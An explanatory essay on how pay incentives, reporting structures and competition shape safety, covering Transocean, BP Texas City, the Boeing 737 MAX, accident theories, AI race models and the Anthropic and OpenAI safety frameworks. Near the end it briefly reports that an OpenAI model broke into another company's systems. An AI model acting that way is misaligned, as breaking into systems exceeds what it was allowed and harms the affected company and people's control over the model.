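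Transocean called 2010 the best year for safety in its history. It wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it based this on two measures, the rate of recordable incidents and a rate of "potential severity". According to Barr's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011), the figures left out the 11 deaths in the Gulf oil spill. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) reported that safety determined a quarter of executives' cash bonuses and that the chief executive's total bonus was $374,062.

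Counting the deaths might not have changed the result much. Suppose a company reduces its recordable injuries from 200 to 150 in a year when 11 workers die in an explosion. If it counts each death as one more injury, the total is 161, still about 20% lower. A fleet-wide average can also improve while one rig becomes more dangerous. The SEC pressed Transocean to publish its past figures for deaths and to compare the Deepwater Horizon's severity rate with those of about 130 other rigs.

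A company's directors can overrule a misleading bonus formula. The National Wildlife Federation's *Gulf Spill Rig Owner* reports that Transocean withheld all executive bonuses for 2009 after four deaths. A year later, after 11 deaths, it paid them. SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families* (2011) reports that the executives gave up the safety portion of their bonuses only after public criticism, donating about $250,000 to the families of the dead.

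### What a yearly measure can detect

Despite these failures, firms may still be right to pay for safety. Managers paid only for output will tend to neglect safety unless they care about it for other reasons, and rewarding a good measure of safety could correct this. A little evidence for this comes from Texas City. The refinery's process safety manager said that staff had completed fewer safety actions on time since 2003, when BP removed on-time completion from the bonus formula. But this was one manager's explanation, and it is hard to reconcile with the Baker Panel's finding that BP's bonus plans had historically included no targets for process safety.

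Paying people to complete safety actions also tempts them to record actions they haven't taken. Before the Texas City explosion, staff had ticked off important steps in the start-up procedure without doing them. A firm that pays for completed inspections therefore needs someone to repeat a sample of them, preferably someone whose bonus does not depend on the result.

Another limit is how often the harm occurs. Suppose careless management doubles the number of accidents of some kind. Chance typically moves a count up or down by about its square root. If a careful plant would have four accidents in a given period, chance moves that number by about two, so the careless plant's eight would stand out. It therefore takes roughly this long to notice the doubling:

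Years needed = 4 / N

Here N is the number of accidents a careful plant has each year.

| Event | Number a year at a careful plant | Time needed to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury | 200 | About a week |
| Serious leak | 4 | 1 year |
| Major explosion | 0.001 | 4,000 years |

A yearly bonus can reward a manager for preventing injuries, and perhaps leaks, but a year without an explosion is almost no evidence of how careful the manager was. Leaks are a better guide than injuries to the danger of an explosion, because most large refinery fires start with a fuel leak. At Texas City, the yearly number of leaks rose by 208, when chance would typically have changed it by about 20. Better reporting might explain some of the rise, but BP was already collecting a far more useful number than the injury rate in its bonus plan.

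Firms can also cut pay after a disaster. BP's chief executive received a 40% smaller bonus for 2005 than for 2004, although the company had just had its best financial year, and the Baker Panel inferred that the explosion was at least part of the reason. Because disasters are rare, such a penalty gives managers little reason to be careful beforehand. If a manager would lose a $50,000 bonus after an explosion, and neglect raises the yearly chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the neglect costs the manager an average of $50 a year, which a production bonus of a few hundred dollars would outweigh.

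AI developers may be making a similar mistake. Kroll and colleagues argue that developers' internal targets reward releases and growth, and that people in the industry treat good scores on benchmarks (standard tests of a model) as proof of safety. Developers can run benchmarks as often as they like, but the scores may reveal little about rare harms that depend on how people use the model. Kroll and colleagues have no data on how AI companies pay their staff, so we cannot tell how much bonuses add to this problem.

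Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests two remedies that do not require a better measure of safety. A firm can give maintenance to a separate employee on a fixed wage, who gains nothing by neglecting it. Pagell and colleagues' findings suggest that this could backfire if that person has little influence over production. The firm can also restrict the task that competes with safety, for example by banning the start-up of a unit until a safety review is complete. Texas City had such a rule, which required senior managers to confirm that everyone not needed had left the area, but nobody carried out the review before the restart on 23 March.

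## Who has the authority to stop the work

A rule that forbids work before a safety review helps only if someone notices that the review is missing and can stop the work. In a large firm, the people who know about a danger often can't act on it. One reason is what Vaughan called structural secrecy, where the way a firm divides its work and reporting keeps safety information from reaching decision makers, even though nobody is hiding it.

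Suppose an engineer's warning has to pass through four managers, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on with its urgency intact. The warning has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of reaching the top that way. Each manager may be behaving sensibly, since executives could not cope if every manager forwarded everything. If the engineer could instead report to one safety officer who answers to the chief executive, the chance would be 70%.

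People responsible for safety can have the power to see test results and records, to raise concerns with someone who has to answer them, and to stop the work until someone has resolved those concerns. The engineers who argued against Challenger's launch had the information and raised their concerns, but they could not stop the launch.

### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed all 346 people on board, are a well-documented example of these powers being separated. Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. The report is highly critical of Boeing and the FAA, both of which suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with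 the regulations.

Under pressure from Airbus's new A320neo, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or modify the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967. Barkett and colleagues explain that modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and would spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. But the modified aircraft, the 737 MAX, had larger engines that made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot.

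Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. The project's chief engineer called avoiding it a "design objective". The objective was close to a constraint, because managers judged safety features partly by whether they might lead the FAA to require the training. In 2013 they rejected a backup speed indicator partly for this reason and partly because of its cost. That year, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

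MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing expected pilots to cope if MCAS malfunctioned, although most did not know it existed. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a problem within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". This was only one test, but it should have prompted more. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots, and the rules did not require it to.

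In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

A faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way the following March. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

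### Who knew and who could stop it

Boeing employees did much of the certification work. The FAA authorised some of them to check on its behalf that designs met its requirements, while Boeing continued to pay them. In 2015 one of these authorised employees asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in 2016, one of them again raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but colleagues discounted the concerns.

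| | What they knew about MCAS | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers and test pilots | The slow response in the simulator; some also questioned repeated activation | Object to colleagues and managers |
| Boeing employees representing the FAA | At least four knew of the simulator result | Object, tell the FAA, or decline to approve the design |
| The chief project engineer | By his own account, not the simulator result, the single sensor or the repeated activation | Refuse to approve the redesign |
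| FAA officials who approved the manual | Not the redesign | Refuse the change or ask for more evidence |

The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee that he had relied on the programme's engineers. He didn't formally supervise any of them, though he thought that in a sense they all worked for him. If his account is accurate, this is structural secrecy, but he had an obvious reason to say that nobody had told him.

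Not all of Boeing's failures fit that description. In August 2017 the company discovered that a warning light, meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. It decided, with the consent of one of the FAA's representatives, to delay the fix until 2020, and it did not tell its customers. By the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA did not consider the light essential for safety, but the light was part of the approved design. The committee called Boeing's conduct concealment. Better internal reporting can reduce structural secrecy, but it will not help much if the people who receive the information withhold it from outsiders.

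The representatives also had reason to fear using their powers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. Giving a regulator the power to stop the work is therefore not enough if its managers are reluctant to use it.

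Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 that schedule pressure was harming quality. When they met, Pierson said the military would pause production in that situation. According to Pierson, the manager replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Boeing continued to increase production. A pause would not have corrected the design of MCAS, but Pierson could not have ordered one however serious the problem was.

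### What Boeing changed

In 2021, Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and moved the unit that certifies aircraft for the FAA away from the design engineers and business divisions. An expert panel required by Congress examined the results, conducting more than 250 interviews and reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The FAA published the panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, in February 2024.

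The panel concluded that the reorganisation had made interference and retaliation harder. But managers could still punish people in the unit through their pay or ranking for temporary lay-offs, and some engineers still reported to their old supervisors in practice. Managers could also end up investigating safety complaints about their own part of the company. Many employees did not trust the official reporting system to keep them anonymous, so they preferred to raise concerns with their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically.

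Boeing could not give the panel any measurements showing whether its changes to the unit had worked. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022. The panel did not examine other manufacturers in the same way, so we cannot tell from its report how unusual Boeing is. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

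While the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. Workers had opened it at the factory to repair some rivets and closed it without four bolts. They had not recorded the opening, so no inspector knew to check that they had closed it properly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) blames Boeing's management of its factory workers and finds that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with such records.

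Boeing already had a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks. It began the system in 2016 under a settlement with the FAA but had not fully implemented it, Manufacturing Dive reported. One worker on the door crew told investigators the crew had been "put in uncharted waters", according to Fortune (2024). After the accident, Boeing replaced the factory's top managers and promised better training for new employees, KBIA (2025) reported.

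The FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month and had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026. In July 2026 it also let Boeing resume certifying that each finished MAX and 787 was fit to fly. FAA and Boeing inspectors had done these checks in alternating weeks for months and had reached similar findings, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). That is good evidence that Boeing's inspectors can apply the standard, but they knew the FAA was comparing results. The comparison also covered finished aircraft, not approval of new designs, where the problems with MCAS arose. In November, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of the FAA's oversight (*FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, Focal News, 2026).

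### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Researchers disagree about how far better organisation can prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that faults can combine in ways operators do not understand, and tight coupling means that they spread before anyone can intervene.

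Perrow's best evidence was the combination of faults at Three Mile Island. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, note that two pressure gauges there gave conflicting information. An extra gauge or alarm can therefore make a plant harder to understand. They also explain that Perrow did not expect reorganisation to solve the problem, because central control makes a system simpler but ties its parts more tightly together, while local control loosens those ties but makes the system more complex.

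Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley reached a more hopeful conclusion, as did the psychologist Karl Weick. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. These organisations trained constantly, kept backups, and let people close to a problem make decisions whatever their rank. Shared goals and procedures kept those decisions consistent, which is how supporters of this view answer Perrow's point about control.

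In one well-known example, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched, and publicly commended the seaman the next day. The seaman could interrupt a very expensive operation and had good reason to admit the mistake.

This research has a weakness, because it mostly examined organisations already known for good results, and others may have had the same practices and still had accidents. Perrow's theory has a different weakness, because it treats accidents as inevitable without predicting how soon they will happen. If a plant has a 1% chance of a major accident each year, it has a 33% chance of having one within 40 years. If good practices cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, the 40-year chance falls to 0.4%. An accident would still be inevitable if the plant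 ran forever, but the plant would probably close first.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear war, and the military seemed to follow many of the practices that high reliability researchers recommend, so this was a hard test for Perrow's theory. But Sagan found a series of dangerous incidents in the records, including some that safety systems had helped to cause.

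During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer learned that it was a false alarm and drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that people had reasons to hide or play down such incidents, which made it harder to learn from them. His work is strong evidence that a good accident record can conceal serious danger. But it does not settle the dispute, because someone stopped each incident before it became a disaster, and high reliability researchers could credit training and backups in some cases.

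Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, tried to reconcile the theories by looking at change over time. In their account, good practices delay drift, but people gradually depart from procedures and may be unable to cope if an emergency then forces everyone to coordinate closely. This account is plausible but hard to disprove, because supporters of high reliability theory can say that any organisation that has an accident had already stopped being highly reliable.

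The Berkeley research also offers little evidence about market competition. The Navy and air traffic control had no competitors, and Diablo Canyon belonged to a utility with a regional monopoly. Aircraft carriers face pressure to launch planes quickly, but the Navy won't lose business to a competitor if a crew pauses to find a tool. Commercial airlines are a better test, because they compete hard and rarely crash. However, their regulator can ground an aircraft model at every US airline at once, so a careful airline need not lose customers to a careless one. US nuclear reactors also became safer after companies bought them to compete in electricity markets, again under strict regulation. High reliability therefore seems possible in a competitive industry, but there is much less evidence that firms can achieve it without outside enforcement.

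### Safety climate and injuries

Many more organisations have taken part in research on safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much priority safety gets in practice. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, asking employees, for example, whether managers ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries. A correlation of −1 would mean that a better climate always went with fewer accidents, and 0 would mean no relationship.

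But an injury can also change people's opinion of their employer. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies that measured safety climate before injuries from those that measured it afterwards. An organisation's climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, while injuries predicted later climate slightly better, at about −0.29. Some of the apparent benefit of a good climate probably arises because having few injuries improves the climate.

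A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If we split workplaces in half by safety climate, roughly 42% of the better half would still have more injuries than the typical workplace, compared with 58% of the worse half. Beus and colleagues found that the part of safety climate that most reliably predicted injuries was whether employees thought managers were committed to safety.

Under-reporting may hide part of the relationship. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) studied construction firms and found that those with a poor safety climate failed to report 81% of the injuries they should have, compared with 47% at firms with a good one. If two such firms each had 100 reportable injuries, the one with the poor climate would report 19 and the other 53, so the first would look much safer in official figures.

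Dov Zohar's 2002 experiment, *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety*, gives better evidence that managers can improve safety. Supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety, based on interviews with those workers. The supervisors' managers saw the results too. Minor injuries fell in these groups, and workers wore earplugs more often. Supervisors in the comparison groups did not change how they talked to workers. The experiment covered one workplace and the injuries were minor, so we cannot assume the same method would prevent an explosion or a faulty aircraft design.

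### Which arrangements have support

Separate reporting lines make sense where a manager could punish someone for delaying a product. The panel's findings at Boeing support this, but they also suggest that separation has a drawback. Some design engineers and certification staff had become hesitant to work together, partly because a heated discussion could look like interference. Pagell and colleagues found that safety and production were most compatible in factories that managed them jointly. A firm could get some of the benefits of both approaches by letting safety staff work with designers every day while someone outside the project decides the safety staff's pay and promotion.

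The evidence for stop-work authority comes mainly from observing organisations such as aircraft carriers, and little of it measures the effect on accidents. Whether people use the authority depends on how managers treat false alarms. Suppose stopping a factory costs $100,000, and a worker's doubt has a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would cost $50 million. Each stop then saves the firm $400,000 on average, after subtracting the cost of stopping, even though 99 of every 100 stops find nothing. If managers criticise workers for the stops that find nothing, workers are unlikely to stop the factory when there is a real fault.

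Cases and surveys give similar support for protecting people who object. Barkett and colleagues recommend that firms record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for the schedule. Kroll and colleagues want firms to reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. Written answers would have made it harder for Boeing to dismiss the question about the single sensor, but nobody can know whether they would have changed the design.

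The evidence is strongest for outside bodies, particularly inspectors who can penalise a firm. Randomised inspections in California reduced ordinary injuries, though nobody has run a comparable test for disasters. Independent investigators such as the NTSB can also discover what a firm's managers missed or hid. Barkett and colleagues recommend the NTSB as a model because it is independent of both the industry and the FAA and publishes its findings in full. But it usually investigates after an accident and cannot enforce its recommendations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in 2025, after calling the FAA's oversight ineffective, the NTSB encouraged the FAA to assess Boeing's safety culture but left the decision to the FAA.

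## Competition between AI developers and promises that depend on rivals

The FAA can ground an aircraft model at every US airline at once, but no regulator can stop all the leading AI developers in the same way. If one developer delays a model for three more months of testing, its competitors can use those months to catch up or pull ahead.

Competition between developers adds to the pressures inside a firm. Managers judge their results partly against those of their peers, so a rival's release can make a model that seemed good enough the day before look inadequate. Competition also lets people who want an earlier release argue that somebody else will soon release something just as dangerous, which safety staff will find hard to answer.

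### How a race can reduce safety

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early mathematical model of a race to build powerful AI. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes the model. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team that performs best wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

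Suppose two teams would rather risk a disaster than lose, and their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. If the weaker team drops all its precautions, it performs at 0.5. The stronger team can then choose a safety level of just under 0.4 and still win, which leaves about a 60% chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.8, the stronger team would have to keep its safety level just under 0.1 to win, and the chance of disaster would be about 90%.

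Armstrong and colleagues found that when the rivalry between teams is strong enough, the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues argue that this result depends on two extreme assumptions, one of which is that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. If luck also affects who wins, a team gains less by cutting corners on safety. It is then often safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities, because teams compete less when they discover a large gap between them.

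The other assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause harm. When Emery and colleagues let the loser's AI cause harm too, the race became more dangerous, partly because teams that are behind take fewer precautions. This version seems closer to the industry, since a developer in third place can still release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

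A much simpler illustration, which is not their model, shows why. Suppose each of n identical firms puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed, and if it wins, it succeeds safely with probability 1 − x. Losing and causing a disaster are both worth nothing to it. Each firm therefore wants to maximise:

(own speed ÷ total speed) × (1 − own speed)

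A little more speed makes a firm more likely to win but less likely to succeed safely. When all the firms choose the same x, these effects balance if n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, which gives:

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

| Number of firms | Share put into speed, which is also the chance of disaster | Each firm's chance of winning safely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 (33%) | 33% |
| 5 | 4/9 (44%) | 11% |
| 10 | 9/19 (47%) | 5% |

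Two firms would both do better if they kept to an agreement to put only 10% each into speed. The chance of disaster would be 10%, and each firm would have a 45% chance of winning safely. But either firm could raise its chance of winning safely to 54% by secretly putting 23% into speed, cutting the other's to 27%. Each firm therefore has reason to break the agreement and to fear that the other will.

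More firms make this race more dangerous because speed and safety compete for the same resources. If some safety work also improved the product, as it did in the factories that managed safety and production together, the firms would give up less safety. In the illustration, a disaster is also no worse for a firm than losing. Managers who feared a disaster more than losing would go slower, however many firms were racing.

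### Racing when winning is a bad bet

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the race is so dangerous that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms keep racing. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

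As an invented example, suppose five equal firms are racing, safe success is worth $100 billion to the winner, and a disaster would cost every firm $200 billion. If the chance of disaster is 40%, even the winner loses $20 billion on average (60% × $100 billion − 40% × $200 billion). A firm that drops out still faces the same risk of disaster, so it expects to lose $80 billion. A firm that stays in has a one-in-five chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to $68 billion.

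The firm stays only because it believes the others will be just as dangerous without it. If its departure lowered the chance of disaster from 40% to 33%, its expected loss after leaving would be $66 billion, and leaving would be the better choice. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much one developer's restraint affects the others. None of these models can be used to estimate that effect, because they use no data on AI companies.

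In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. Below it, extra resources can make the race safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed, while above it they make the race more dangerous. A government that restricted computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only two or three developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. However, competition also helps prevent a concentration of power, as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman point out in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and the model does not include this benefit.

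The researchers also found that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to go more slowly, provided that its rivals believe it. In the two-firm illustration, if one firm publicly and irrevocably limits its speed to 28% instead of 33%, its rival's best response is to slow down to 32%. The chance of disaster falls to 30%, and both firms become slightly more likely to win safely. But if the first firm limits itself to 10%, its rival slows down only to 23%, and the first firm's chance of winning safely drops from 33% to 27%.

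### Anthropic's pause commitment

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take if their models have particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI.

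Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

But the commitment had an escape clause from the beginning. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then make the case for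 regulation to the US government.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Protecting models from theft by the most capable governments is now mainly a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

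The company's main reason resembles the logic of the race models. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, and those tests alone cannot show that a model is dangerous. Longer laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models exist before the trials finish. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and one company might be unable to provide some safeguards that later levels might need.

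Williams and Freund also note that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. A refinery worker who hides a cut hand to protect colleagues' bonuses has the same kind of incentive.

### What Anthropic will do if its rivals do the same

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic promises in relation to its competitors. All the rows of this table except the bottom one come from that appendix. The bottom row shows a case they do not cover.

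| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
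| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is greatest when a competitor is close behind and willing to drop its precautions. Anthropic promises least in that situation, which is consistent with its argument that a pause would then achieve little. But the promise to delay therefore gives no protection in the kind of race that people worry about most.

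The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A less capable model could still be dangerous, but the appendix would not require the company to hold it back.

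Anthropic remains free to do more than it has promised. It added in April that it might pause in other circumstances, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. These statements are some evidence of the company's intentions, but a competitor or regulator cannot rely on them as they could on a commitment.

Anthropic has replaced the pause commitment with a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company must assess the overall danger, explain why it decided to proceed, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models. When that comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the report.

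Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information readers need to judge its conclusions. Since April the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely.

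Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking such a public promise would have drawn intense scrutiny. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. They argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

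They became more positive after studying the policy closely. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard, and no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, it would have a reason to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. On balance, they preferred honesty about what the company would do to a commitment it would not follow.

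That judgement is reasonable if the old promise was empty, but some evidence suggests it was not. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better methods for blocking dangerous requests, and that it put the required protections in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost. The new risk reports may create some of the same pressure. Mines became safer when their owners had to tell investors about safety violations. But inspectors found those violations and the law required the owners to report them, whereas Anthropic writes its own assessment.

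### OpenAI's provision for rival releases

In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will not release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

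OpenAI announced this version in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which also explains when the company might relax its safeguards. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

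These conditions make the provision stricter than Anthropic's old escape clause in one way, because a competitor has to have released a dangerous system. Under Anthropic's clause, a competitor only had to be on track to pass a threshold. The public acknowledgement would also let outsiders see that OpenAI had changed its standard.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 5% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each further developer that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Ten such developers would together double the risk, yet each could truthfully say it had made little difference. Staying more protective than the rival doesn't solve this either, because the whole industry's standard can fall a long way if each developer stays just above the least careful one.

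It is unclear whether the provision will survive. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one of its models broke into another company's systems and OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, may have reached the Critical level for hacking. In its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to cover training as well as release but did not mention what it would do about rivals. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices.

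OpenAI has a separate document for meeting its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, states that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce them. The rule makes no exception for a rival's behaviour. However, OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable, and its competitors' releases could still influence that decision.

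### Whether the promises are constraints

A promise constrains a company if the company keeps it even when doing so is expensive. As written, Anthropic's promise to maintain its present protections is a constraint that applies whatever competitors do. But those protections are already in place at a cost the company calls reasonable, so keeping them does little to test the promise. The roadmap of future safety work contains goals that Anthropic openly says are not hard commitments. The company's promise to copy a competitor's better safeguard is also a goal, because it requires effort but not delay.

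Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when the evidence about its competitors is good enough. OpenAI's release rule applies from the start, but OpenAI may loosen it after a rival's release. Anthropic's old policy was similar to OpenAI's. As Williams and Freund put it, the company used to start from a high level of safeguards that it might lower, and now starts from a lower level that it might raise. The two arrangements could lead to the same result if every developer knew exactly what the others were doing, but the starting level matters a great deal when they are unsure.

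Both companies can also rewrite their promises. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise it, though people easily got the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic kept its standard when that was manageable and changed it before the most demanding requirements applied. Firms usually treat goals this way, but a firm might also do this if it had sincerely concluded that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous, so we cannot tell from the change whether Anthropic cared more about safety or its competitive position.

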